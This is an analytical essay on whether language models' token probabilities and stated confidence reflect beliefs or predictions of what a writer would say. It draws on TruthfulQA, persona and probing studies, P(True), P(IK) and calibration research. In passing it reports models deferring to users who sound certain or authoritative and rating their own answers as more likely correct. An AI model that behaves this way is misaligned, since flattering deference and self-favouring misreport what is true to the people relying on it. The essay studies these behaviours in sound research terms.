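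Lin, Hilton and Evans built TruthfulQA from questions that they expected some people to answer falsely. They tried an initial set on the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and threw out those that it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used this experience to write another 380 without testing them on the model. An answer counted as true if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" passed, and they judged separately whether it was informative. A person with internet access gave true answers to 94% of a sample of the questions, while the largest GPT-3 gave true answers to 20.4% of the full set.

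The smallest version of GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, gave true answers to 37.0% of the questions, and the figure fell with each increase in size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Larger models learn their training text more closely, including superstitions like this one.

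The selection procedure could have produced the same trend, since more than half of the questions had been kept after testing on the largest GPT-3. But GPT-Neo/J, a family of models that played no part in the selection, fell from 43.6% at 125 million parameters to 26.8% at 6 billion. Lin and colleagues also turned the questions into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words, for example by asking about the origin of chocolate chip cookies instead of fortune cookies. Larger models did better on these, so the form of the questions didn't cause the decline.

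Part of the decline comes from small models giving uninformative answers, which count as true. The smallest GPT-3 gave informative answers 72.7% of the time and the largest 97.6%, and the share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly with size, from 14.2% to 18.2%. In another version of the test, Lin and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assigned to prewritten true and false answers, so models could not give vague ones. Larger models did worse on this version too, and no model did significantly better than guessing.

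Both readings fit this, since a larger model could be better at predicting people's mistakes or could share more of them. The results don't show whether the model had the right answer available but gave the popular one anyway.

### The same questions with the options in view

Kadavath and colleagues got a different result when they gave Anthropic's base models the TruthfulQA questions with lettered answer options. The large models were well calibrated, and performance didn't decline with model size.

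In Lin and colleagues' version with ready-made answers, the model sees only the question, and the researchers compute how probable each answer is as a continuation. With lettered options, the model processes all the answers before it puts a probability on a letter. This difference probably matters more than the choice of models. Lin and colleagues report that larger versions of an earlier Anthropic model also did worse in their format, unless extra training had built a prompt for honest and helpful answers into the model's parameters.

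A model that predicted the average person's choice would give popular errors high probabilities and be overconfident on this test. The large models were calibrated in the lettered format, so they can't have been predicting that choice, though calibrated models can still be wrong often.

A defender of the credence reading can argue that the lettered result better measures what the models believe. When the options are hidden, the probability of "seven years of bad luck" partly reflects how popular the phrase is, so on this view the original format never measured credence. It also did not measure the assent ratio, which requires asking whether a particular claim is true.

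The view that token probabilities predict what a writer would say explains the two results at least as well. Questions about broken mirrors with lettered answers mostly come from quizzes, and people who mark quizzes about superstitions usually know that they are superstitions. A question about mirrors without lettered answers can come from anyone. The layout would then change the probability by changing who the writer is likely to be.

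However, a lettered list also shows the model the true answer, which is easier to recognise than to produce. To test whether this or the implied writer explains the improvement, a researcher could keep the options visible and fill the prompt with earlier answers that are all superstitious. Seeing the options would explain the improvement if the large models stayed calibrated, and the implied writer would explain it if they began to pick the superstitions.

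### Changing the person who answers

In the version where the model composes its own answers, Lin and colleagues varied the supposed writer by putting different texts before the questions they gave to the largest GPT-3.

| Text before the question | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions with plain answers (the default) | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| Nothing | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% |
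| The opening of a blog post | 35.7% | 86.9% | 24.0% |
| A chat between two users | 47.5% | 75.0% | 23.3% |
| Answers from a careful professor | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Answers from a conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

The professor is told to research each answer, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. His answers are true nearly three times as often as the default ones, mostly because he declines to answer. The share of answers that are both true and informative rises only from 18.2% to 21.4%. The blog post and the chat also changed how often GPT-3 gave a definite answer much more than how often it gave one that was both true and informative.

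The conspiracy prompt gives clearer evidence. It contains three questions, with answers about secret puppet masters, the coming arrest of Barack Obama and the benefits of crystals and psychic mediums. None of this concerns the sweetener aspartame, but after this prompt GPT-3 answered that aspartame causes cancer, diabetes and several other illnesses. After the professor's prompt, it answered that aspartame "is not known to cause any health problems". GPT-3's answers were as informative with the conspiracy prompt as with the default one, so vagueness can't explain why the share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 18.2% to 10.9%.

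These figures describe only the model's answers. The researchers had the model take the most probable token at each step, so a changed answer shows that the probabilities changed but not by how much. Changes too small to alter which token was most probable would have left the answer the same.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that a model infers from the prompt which group of sources the writer belongs to, and continues the text accordingly. Reliable sources, for example, tend to share features such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. Joshi and colleagues call what such a group has in common a persona.

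Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, a model tuned to follow instructions. They used a simple classifier to predict whether Alpaca's answer to a TruthfulQA question would be true, based on the model's internal activity after it had processed the question but before it produced an answer. The classifier's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was about 65%, better than guessing but far from reliable. They think the classifier picks up the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

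They also trained Alpaca further on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on 164 others. According to an automated judge, true answers rose from 39.0% to 74.4%, while training on false answers instead cut them to 9.8%. The extra training can hardly have supplied the missing facts, since knowing that blood type doesn't influence personality doesn't help answer a question about climate. Alpaca seems to have had many of the facts already but given the popular answer anyway. If so, either its original answers didn't express its beliefs or the training reversed its beliefs on dozens of unrelated subjects at once.

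Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA, so part of the gain may just reflect Alpaca learning to deny things. On 83 questions about misconceptions from another collection, the share of answers that human judges rated true rose from 54.2% to 59.4%, which is well within the margin of error. Training on false answers still lowered that share to 30.7%.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained a small network from scratch on arithmetic equations, each labelled with the agent that produced it. Every operator had a true meaning and a false one. Truthful agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful ones at most 20% of the time. The researchers then changed only the agent's name, so the equation and its correct result stayed the same. The probability that the network gave the correct result rose with the agent's truthfulness,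 provided that the truthful agents formed a recognisable group. When each agent was truthful about different operators, the results varied widely.

The experiment by Joshi and colleagues shows that training a network on prediction makes its probabilities follow a label that carries information about the writer. This is what we would expect if the probabilities are predictions of what a writer would say. But this network is a poor candidate for having beliefs in any case, because the researchers chose at random which meaning of an operator to call true, so only the agents' habits distinguished truth from falsehood. A large model trained on ordinary text might respond the same way to a label such as "Professor Smith", but it also has much more information about the world.

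### Writers who leave out the obvious

Writers can also mislead a predictor by not mentioning what everybody knows, which is called reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) found that "green banana" appears about 4.3 times as often as "yellow banana" in a large collection of books. If real bananas matched those counts, about 81% of the green or yellow ones would be green.

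To see how such text affects language models, they asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 objects comes in each of 11 colours. They compared the ratings with the probabilities that 14 text-only models gave the colours in sentences such as "Most bananas are yellow". The models' probabilities matched the colours mentioned in text more closely than the colours people reported. By most measures, the models were furthest from the ratings for objects with one typical colour, such as carrots. Books name a colour in 5.6 of every 100 mentions of such objects, compared with 20.3 for objects that come in any colour, such as cars and shirts.

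These results don't fit the credence reading, since a model with accurate beliefs about carrots wouldn't be so far off. They don't fit the stronger form of the writer reading either. Someone who begins a sentence with "Most bananas are" is making a general statement and will finish it with "yellow". Writers mostly mention green bananas when a particular banana is unripe and they have a reason to say so. A model that worked out what the writer wanted to convey, rather than following the frequency of word pairs, would distinguish these cases. The models were small by current standards, so larger ones may do better.

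### Comparing answers with internal states

If a model predicts what mistaken writers would say while representing the right answer internally, a probe of its internal states should sometimes give high confidence to the true answer when the model gives high confidence to a false one. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) looked for such cases in two base models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared the probabilities a model gave to two answers with the output of a probe trained on labelled examples. In one illustration, the model gives a high probability to "yes" when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while the probe favours "no".

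The probes were more accurate than the models' answers, but by very different margins. On yes-or-no questions from web searches, the probe for GPT-J scored 62.5% and the model's answers scored 61.8%. On science exam questions, the scores were 88.6% and 84.1%. On CREAK, a set of true and false claims that crowdworkers wrote, they were 71.0% and 50.4%.

Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of disagreement. In confabulation, the answer is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure. In deception, both are confident and only the probe is right. They take the term "deception" from earlier work and don't mean that the model intends to deceive. In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the answers do better on others.

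A model that predicts what mistaken people would write, while having better information itself, should show deception. Liu and colleagues found deception in significant numbers only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. On the other datasets, most disagreements involved uncertainty on one side. The rarity of deception is only weak evidence against the writer reading, because the datasets weren't built around popular errors. Even the CREAK cases are doubtful, since the answers there were right 50.4% of the time, about what guessing would give, which suggests that the prompt didn't work. Liu and colleagues used one prompt template per experiment and thought better prompts would probably change the results, especially on CREAK.

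Wagner and Abend object that the comparison assumes answer probabilities should match the chance of being correct. If the model is giving its best guess, as the coin guesser does, its answer will be more confident than the probe even when both reflect the same belief about the facts. This explains much of what Liu and colleagues call confabulation, and it fits their finding that the probes were much better calibrated than the answers.

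But the objection doesn't explain the gap in accuracy. Moving all the probability onto the favoured answer doesn't change which answer is favoured, so a good guesser with the probe's information would be right as often as the probe. Some of the probe's advantage must come from the labelled examples. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on true question-and-answer pairs, its answers were 6.9% more accurate than the probe's on the science questions and 4.0% more accurate on CREAK, but slightly less accurate on the web searches.

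Heterogeneity is also hard to explain as good guessing. A weighted average of the two sets of probabilities was more accurate than the probe alone in four of six cases, and for GPT-J on the science questions it raised accuracy from 88.6% to 90.5%. If the answer probability were only a sharpened version of the probe's number, both would favour the same answer, and so would any average of them. So the two methods seem to use partly different information, which makes it harder to argue that the network has a single degree of belief that the probe measures well and the answer measures badly.

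### Separating the writer from the evidence

A defender of the credence reading can reply to many of these experiments that changing the prompt may change the evidence as well as the speaker. If a text reports that a toxicologist has declared aspartame safe, a sensible reader raises her credence that it is safe.

The reply doesn't work for the conspiracy prompt, which contains no testimony about aspartame. Three absurd answers on other subjects shouldn't make a sensible reader think that aspartame causes lupus. The defender could instead say that the prompt changes the question from whether aspartame is harmful to what a conspiracy theorist would answer. But any prompt, even a plain question with no name attached, can be taken to ask what some writer would answer. The credence reading then needs a rule for telling which prompts elicit the model's own view, and Hofweber and colleagues' standard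 question, "Is it the case that p?", doesn't provide one.

Recent experiments that vary authority mostly have the same problem. Qi (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, tried to persuade four language models to change their answers on 12 health-science claims, and varied the authority of the source separately from the quality of the evidence. The models differed substantially in how easily they were persuaded, but all of them barely moved on clearly false claims. Settling the dispute requires separating authority from evidence in this way, but Qi varied the authority of whoever was trying to persuade the model, not that of the supposed writer of the answer. A sensible believer also gives more weight to a better source, so movement towards authority fits both readings.

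*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) varies whether the person asking is a novice, an expert or someone who just wants a claim verified. It cites several studies in which models deferred more to users who sounded certain or had an authoritative role. The models may have treated what those users said as evidence, or they may have predicted what an obliging assistant would say.

Other experiments change who answers, but they also change the question. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) gives a model 22 personas and measures the probability of "Me" when the model is asked who wrote a text. The right answer depends on who "me" is, so the probability should change whether it is a degree of belief or a prediction of what a writer would say. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) prompts a model to rely on what a typical person of a given nationality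 would consider factual, and a model with firm beliefs of its own could follow that instruction.

A better experiment would vary the evidence and the writer independently. It could use a claim the model can't have learned anything about, such as that an invented village has a railway station. The prompt first gives a record, from a source unconnected with the person answering, that makes the claim either 90% or 10% likely. It then introduces someone who hasn't seen the record. She is either a resident, who affirms 98% of true claims about the village and 2% of false ones, or a visitor who came once, years ago, and affirms 70% of true claims and 40% of false ones. A list of each person's earlier answers, with corrections, could convey these rates. The prompt ends by asking whether the village has a station, and the researcher divides the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of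 "Yes" and "No".

| Record makes the claim | Credence reading, either person | Writer reading, resident | Writer reading, visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% likely | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 10% likely | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.43 |

The last two columns come from weighting each person's rates by the chance that the claim is true. Replacing the resident with the visitor lowers the number in the top row and raises it in the bottom row. If the visitor's involvement were evidence about whether the station exists, it would move both numbers in the same direction. The record has to come from an unconnected source because a record the visitor had compiled herself would be less trustworthy, and that could also move a sensible reader's credence towards the middle.

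*Represented but misread* (2026), which tests whether models can tell human writing from AI writing, describes a careful way to take such a measurement. The researchers added up the probabilities of different spellings of each answer and averaged the results over both orders of the two options. They also excluded conditions in which the two answers together received less than 30% of the probability, which is a useful precaution here too.

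Base models are the best place to start. If a tuned assistant gave 0.9 and 0.1 whichever writer the prompt named, that would look like a degree of belief, but post-training might only have taught the model to predict the same well-informed writer every time.

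## Whether asking a model to judge its own answer separates belief from prediction

A quiz contestant's answer may be a guess, but you can learn something about what she believes by asking her afterwards whether she thinks it's right. Several methods similarly ask a language model to judge its own answer. They would help the case for reading token probabilities as degrees of belief if the number they produce depended on the model's information and not on what people tend to write.

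### Marking an answer true or false

Kadavath and colleagues call the simplest version P(True). Suppose the question is who was the third president of the United States, and the model, sampled at temperature 1, answers "James Monroe". (The correct answer is Thomas Jefferson.) They then give the model a new prompt containing the question, the proposed answer and two lettered options, True and False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the letter for "True".

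Asking a model whether its answer is true avoids two difficulties with using the answer's own probability. "Jefferson" and "Thomas Jefferson" no longer split the probability between them, because only two replies matter, the letters that stand for "True" and "False". The method also works for questions with several right answers. A model asked to name a celebrated civil rights leader might put 0.5 on Martin Luther King and 0.1 on Rosa Parks, but nearly 1 on "True" for both. Kadavath and colleagues met this second difficulty in programming problems, where larger models wrote more varied correct solutions, so variety was a poor sign that a model couldn't solve a problem.

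Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, on trivia questions, arithmetic, school word problems, short Python functions and story passages with a missing word. In almost all cases, larger models judged their own answers better. Answers to which the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. This advantage grew with model size, and Kadavath and colleagues conclude that models' ability to check answers improves faster than their ability to produce them.

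Answers from smaller models were easier to judge than answers from larger ones, whatever the size of the judging model. That makes sense, since a model's own mistakes are answers it already gave a fairly high probability.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) also reports that the True/False check does better than the average likelihood of the answer's tokens. It compares them on school science questions using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and always saying 0.5 scores 0.25. Phi-2, a small model, scored 0.269 with token likelihood and 0.204 with the check. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B improved from 0.427 to 0.370, which is still worse than always saying 0.5.

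### What the extra samples and examples add

Kadavath and colleagues got better judgments by showing the model five of its own answers before asking it to judge one of them. For a question about the third US president, the list might contain Jefferson twice, and Monroe, Adams and Washington once each. The gain was large on tasks with short answers and smaller on word problems and code.

This improvement counts against the view that P(True) simply reports the model's credence. The five answers all came from the model, so they add no new information about American history. They do show how the model spreads its probability across answers, which the network can't normally see when it reads back a single answer. A believer with full access to her own credences would learn nothing from such a list, so the improvement suggests that P(True) without the list misses some of the information in the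 answer probabilities. The model may still have a credence that P(True) measures incompletely, since people also judge an idea better after thinking of alternatives.

Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually lay near 0.5. Giving the model 20 examples of marked answers improved calibration considerably, but did much less to help the model separate right answers from wrong ones.

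The formula for a writer's answer explains this pattern well if we treat the person who marks the answer as the writer. Here c is the probability that the proposed answer is right, and h and f are the chances that the marker approves a right answer and a wrong one. A perfect prediction of her verdict is then

P(True) = f + (h − f)·c.

Suppose one answer has c = 0.9 and another has c = 0.2. For a careless marker with h = 0.6 and f = 0.45, the predictions are 0.585 and 0.48. For a careful marker with h = 0.98 and f = 0.02, they are 0.884 and 0.212. The first answer gets the higher prediction with both markers, but only the careful marker's predictions are close to c. On the writer reading, the model infers from the examples that this marker has the answer sheet, which changes the scale of its predictions but not their order.

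Defenders of the credence reading can reply that the examples explain the task and the model had its credences all along. If so, the number near 0.5 that the model gave before seeing the examples wasn't its credence, and we need to know which prompt elicits the real one.

### The marker is also a writer

P(True) is still the probability of an answer token. The model is predicting what someone would write after a question, a proposed answer and a choice between True and False, instead of after the question alone. Kadavath and colleagues themselves describe the True/False question as being about accepted truth "according to humans".

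P(True) equals c only when the supposed marker knows the answer. If she believes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and the model has proposed arthritis, a good prediction of her verdict gives "True" a high probability. If she knows no more than the model and has to choose, she always picks the more likely verdict, as the coin guesser does, so a good prediction is close to 0 or 1.

The five tasks are poorly suited to separating belief from prediction because their answer keys seldom contain popular errors. A sum has one answer, and a Python function passes its tests or fails them. A better test would have the model judge popular errors after each of two sets of examples on unrelated subjects, one with verdicts from a careful marker and the other with verdicts from a superstitious marker. If P(True) for the arthritis answer were higher after the superstitious marker's examples,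 the model would be following that marker's verdicts.

P(True) could still be informative if it were out of line with the probability of the first answer. A model might give a popular error most of the probability and then assign that error a low P(True). That would show that the original probability wasn't the model's whole view of the matter, but not that P(True) was its belief. The model could instead be predicting the judgment of a marker who is better informed than the person whose answer it first predicted.

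### Whose answer is it?

Kadavath and colleagues point out that language models typically have no explicit way to tell whether they or someone else wrote a piece of text, so the term "self-evaluation" can mislead by suggesting that the model recognises the answer as its own. If a person typed "James Monroe" into the second prompt, P(True) would be the same.

A chat model's input marks which messages come from the user and which from the assistant. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) put the same answer in either a user message or an assistant message and measured the model's confidence in it with P(True), a written percentage and a verbal description. According to Kim and Kang's (2026) summary of the result in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, a chat model is more confident in its own answer than in the same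 answer from a user.

Changing the label on an answer from the user's to the model's doesn't change whether the answer is true. A model that predicts how an assistant continues a conversation would still rate the answer higher when it is labelled as the model's own, since assistants tend to stand by what they have just said. Someone reporting her beliefs might do the same if she had reason to think herself more reliable than the user. But the model has the same information about the question under either label, and it already used that information to produce the answer, so treating its authorship as further evidence would count the same evidence twice.

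Models show some preference for their own answers even when the answers aren't labelled as theirs. Kim and Kang gave five tuned models proposed answers without saying where they came from, and asked for the probability that each was correct. On questions a model had got wrong, it rated its own wrong answer 0.044 higher on average than another model's, and about as high as the right answer. Kim and Kang suggest that the model may be agreeing with what it believes, without recognising its own work. We would expect this result if the model held a false belief, but also if it predicted the same mistaken writer both when answering and when judging.

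*Not One Belief* (2026) tracks P(True) over a conversation. It ranked correct answers well both before and after a second turn. It barely moved when the user asked again or agreed, and moved mainly when someone contradicted the answer. Ignoring mere repetition is sensible for someone who holds a belief, but one would also expect it of a marker with an answer sheet, who has no reason to change her verdict because someone asked twice.

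### P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues also studied P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", which is further from ordinary text prediction. It is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, without reference to any particular answer. To estimate it, they added an output to the network, separate from those that give the next-token probabilities, and trained it along with the rest of the network.

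The training labels came from comparing 30 sampled answers to each trivia question with the answer key. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The training used log loss, which is lowest for that question when the model outputs 20/30, or about 0.67.

These labels record what the model did, not what an author wrote, and the output isn't the probability of any word, so P(IK) can't be a prediction of what a writer would put next. It is more like a person's being 67% sure that she'll get a question right before she has thought of an answer, which is a belief about herself and the question rather than a credence in an answer. This comparison has limits, though. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model is asked for a composite integer from 1 to 100, meaning a whole number that is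 the product of two smaller ones. A model that named numbers in that range at random would be right about three times in four, so its P(IK) should be about 0.75, even if it had no idea what "composite" meant.

On new trivia questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated in the larger models. The harder test is whether it works on tasks that weren't in its training. The table gives the 52-billion-parameter model's AUROC, which is the chance that a question the model can usually answer gets a higher P(IK) than one it usually can't. Guessing scores 0.5.

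| Task | P(IK) trained on trivia only | P(IK) trained on trivia, arithmetic, missing words and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing words in stories | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia alone carried over very well to arithmetic but only a little to story passages. Calibration carried over less well. P(IK) was mostly too low on new tasks, and it was low for nearly every question on the story passages.

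P(IK) also changed sensibly with information in the prompt, though its training questions had come without any. It was 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and placing a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%. In word problems, longer hints raised it more than shorter ones. Hints that led to a wrong answer also raised it, but less than good hints did, and hints from a different problem lowered it.

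### Does P(IK) measure the model or the question?

A question is easier for anyone when the answer is printed above it, so P(IK) might measure how hard a question is in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different training text. One was trained on four passes through a high-quality collection, and the other on a single pass through that collection plus a larger, lower-quality one from the web. They trained P(IK) separately in each model and then looked at trivia questions that only one of the two got right.

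Model A's average P(IK), its estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on the questions that only B got right and 0.409 on those that only A got right. Each model was more confident on the questions it got right, but only by 6 or 7 percentage points. If P(IK) gave a model good access to its own knowledge, the gap should be much wider, because one model was right and the other wrong on every one of these questions.

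They also trained each model to predict the other's successes. Model B predicted B's successes better than model A did (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), but both models predicted A's successes equally well (0.863).

Later work has found even less evidence of privileged access. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested how well each of five models predicted the correctness of all five, and found no systematic advantage when a model predicted its own results. Such tests are hard to interpret partly because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) notes that this overlap can help a predictor built on one model predict another's correctness, and therefore compares predictors on questions where the models disagree. Kadavath and colleagues had also restricted their first comparison to such questions, and that comparison produced the small gap.

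If another model can predict a model's successes about as well as the model itself can, P(IK) looks more like an outside observer's estimate of which questions the model will get wrong than like introspection. It is still evidence about whether an answer is likely to be true, so it can help people decide when to check the model's work.

P(IK) also depends on the answer key. Suppose a model answers the knuckle question 30 times and says "arthritis" in 27 of them. If the key repeats the popular error, training pushes P(IK) towards 0.9. With an accurate key, training pushes it towards 0.1 at most, since only the other three answers could be right. An accurate key might even teach the extra output to recognise questions that often get superstitious answers, which would make P(IK) low where the answer's own probability is misleadingly high. But the knowledge of which answers are superstitions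 would then come partly from whoever wrote the key.

A test can avoid relying on an answer key by asking a model only about its own behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) asks, for example, whether a certain edit to a prompt would change the model's answer, then checks the reply against what the model does with the edited prompt, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Such a test can show that a model predicts its own answers accurately, but not whether it takes those answers to be true.

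### Writing the probability down

The remaining method is to ask the model for a number. Wagner and Abend call this second-order prediction because the model outputs a distribution over outcomes instead of a single outcome.

To argue for it, they return to the coin guesser, whose answer of "heads" doesn't show how likely she thinks heads is. If she believes the chance is 70% and has to report it, the accurate answer is "70%". A model that predicts her perfectly then puts a probability near 1 on the tokens "70%". This causes no problem, because the reader takes the chance of heads from the text, not from the token probabilities.

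Wagner and Abend accept that models' stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, and that it is hard to write out a distribution over long replies such as stories. They regard these as defects in a model's knowledge or reasoning, which ordinary post-training can improve. Fixing token probabilities, by contrast, would mean changing the training text or the loss.

Training can reward a model for accurately stating how likely its answer is to be right, as well as for giving the right answer. Suppose an answer has a two-in-three chance of being right, and training penalises the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The average penalty is 0.333 for stating 100%, 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.222 for stating 67%, which is the lowest possible. Rewarding the right answer instead pushes that answer's own probability towards 1. *ConfTuner* (2025) rewards accurate stated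 probabilities by training the model's probabilities over a fixed set of confidence tokens, using a score designed to favour the number closest to the true chance of being correct.

However, a number fitted to an answer key during training reflects the key's mistakes. The argument about the coin also assumes that the supposed writer has the right probability in mind and wants to report it. Wagner and Abend make the first assumption explicit, noting that the written number matches the world only if the writer's belief is unbiased.

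### Why would an imitator of people be calibrated?

This problem is sharper for base models. When a base model writes "70%", it is continuing a text in which somebody gave a probability, and people are often bad at giving probabilities. This point came up in discussion of *Are language models good at making predictions?* (dynomight, 2023), a post in which GPT-4 forecast 5,000 questions from the prediction market Manifold. GPT-4 was overconfident, since events it called 20% likely happened about 35% to 40% of the time, and those it called 80% likely happened about 60% to 75% of the time. Some of the questions were frivolous, which may have hurt its results.

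A commenter, Tao Lin, replied that chat models are badly calibrated while base models are sometimes perfectly calibrated. dynomight found this intuitive, since log loss rewards accurate next-token probabilities. Another commenter, Sune, wrote that it would be intuitive if one had the model continue a story many times and counted how often the event happened. But here the model writes a number, which would apparently be calibrated only if the forecasts in the training text were too, and Sune thought that very unlikely. dynomight said this had convinced them completely. A third commenter, justinpombrio, wrote that calibrated predictions of text don't imply that the probabilities in the text are calibrated.

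A model that imitates well-calibrated writers can still state badly calibrated confidence. Suppose everyone who writes a percentage has looked up the answer first. They write "100%" about true claims and "0%" about false ones, so they are perfectly calibrated. Now suppose a base model has no idea whether a claim is true and gives it an even chance. To predict the text well, it should put 0.5 on "100%" and 0.5 on "0%". When sampling produces "100%", such claims will be true only half the time. The model has made the best possible prediction of the text, but its written numbers are overconfident.

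We can still recover the 50% by averaging the numbers the model might state, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. This average is calibrated whenever the writers are. It isn't visible in a single reply, and although a researcher could calculate it from the token probabilities, the stated number was meant to replace those.

justinpombrio also argued that if people round to the nearest 10%, an imitator will round too, and this will limit how well calibrated it can be. Rounding mostly has a different cost. If the claims that a model rounds to 70% have chances between 65% and 75% and average 70%, its numbers are calibrated, but they no longer distinguish the likelier claims from the others.

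A model that imitates badly calibrated people might still be calibrated. Where writers err in different directions, the weighted average of their numbers cancels some of the errors. A prompt could also suggest a careful forecaster, or show the model past forecasts and their outcomes. The exchange doesn't test these explanations or give figures for a base model's written percentages, so the calibration that Sune found puzzling may not exist. The calibration of base models described earlier was in their token probabilities and sampled answers.

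### Human habits in stated probabilities

Tuned models behave in some of the ways one would expect if they were imitating people. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, had 11 models answer questions from six sets and state how likely they were to be right. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on some easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long found in people.

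The resemblance doesn't show that the models copied the pattern from people. Michael and colleagues note that the simplest explanation of the human pattern is noise. If confidence follows difficulty only loosely, any system will be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

One question set from Michael and colleagues is useful because it doesn't need recorded answers. The prompt gives a person's sex and current age, and the model guesses the age at which they will die and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers calculated the true chance from American life tables. Five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, stated an average chance of 53.5%, and the true average was 54.2%. Six chat models stated 66.5%, and the true average was 52.8%. Five of the six chat models rounded the chances they stated at least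 99% of the time, while one reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so only 18% of the time.

A reasoning model can calculate a probability before stating it, which makes the number depend less on what people usually say. This is the best case for treating stated probabilities as evidence of belief. But an actuary would write the same number, so the test can't distinguish a model that believes it from one that predicts what an actuary would write.

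### Stated and token probabilities side by side

Neither token probabilities nor written confidence scores are better calibrated everywhere, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The written score in such models therefore seems to be little more than a stock phrase. The spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better.

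Kim and Kang show that the comparison between token probability and stated probability depends on the prompt. They took five tuned models and four sets of questions, kept each answer and its stated probability fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. The token probability averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and its probability. Its AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while the stated probability's stayed at 0.702. The change of prompt reversed which measure did better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

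A fixed belief about the answer shouldn't jump from 0.149 to 0.732 because the instructions changed, but much of the jump probably comes from wording. After a bare question, a chat model is likely to begin with a full sentence, which leaves little probability for a short answer. When Kim and Kang used lettered options, where wording hardly matters, the choice of prompt never reversed the ranking by AUROC, and the calibration gap stayed small for four of the five models. The result is therefore a strong reason not to compare raw probabilities from different prompts, but weaker evidence about belief.

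Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, varied the evidence in prompts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Some prompts contained what they call coincidental evidence, which gives the right answer for a bad reason, such as a guess or a vague memory. This slightly raised the models' confidence as measured by token probabilities and sampled answers, much as good evidence did. On science questions, GPT-4o's stated confidence rose from 0.925 without evidence to 0.986 with good evidence, but fell to 0.902 with coincidental evidence.

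Kim and colleagues count the rise in token probability as a failure to notice that the evidence is unreliable. Wagner and Abend's distinction suggests that the rise could be reasonable. If you have only a vague memory to go on, the answer you remember is still your best one, so you should become more likely to give it while still reporting low confidence. GPT-4o's results fit this pattern, but Kim and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in stated confidence between reliable and unreliable evidence. GPT-3.5's results on school word problems don't fit it. Its stated confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.99 when the prompt contained faulty reasoning that ended in the right number.

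## Whether the probabilities fit together as one believer's would

Researchers can also compare a model's probabilities with one another, without knowing which claims are true. A rational believer who is 70% confident that a claim is true is 30% confident that it is false. She is also at least as confident that it will rain this week as that it will rain on Tuesday. Credences that obey all the rules of probability are coherent. If a model's token probabilities are a rational believer's credences, they should be coherent too, but predictions of what different people would write in answer to different questions needn't be. Incoherence therefore seems to favor the writer reading, and coherence the credence reading, though both inferences are weaker than they look.

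### A claim and its negation

The simplest check for a claim p is to ask "Is it the case that p?" and, in a fresh prompt, "Is it the case that not-p?", then add the two probabilities of "Yes". One question isn't enough because the assent ratio makes its figures for "Yes" and "No" add up to 1 by definition.

Suppose the prompts suggest agreeable people, who say yes to 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. If p has an even chance of being true, a perfect predictor of their answers gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Not-p also has an even chance of being true, so "Yes" gets 0.6 there too, and the two probabilities add up to 1.2. Both predictions are correct, because a person asked about either claim has a 60% chance of saying yes.

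The general case uses the same letters as before: c for the chance that p is true, and h and f for the chances that the writer affirms a true claim and a false one. If h and f are the same for p and not-p, the sum is

[c·h + (1 − c)·f] + [(1 − c)·h + c·f] = h + f.

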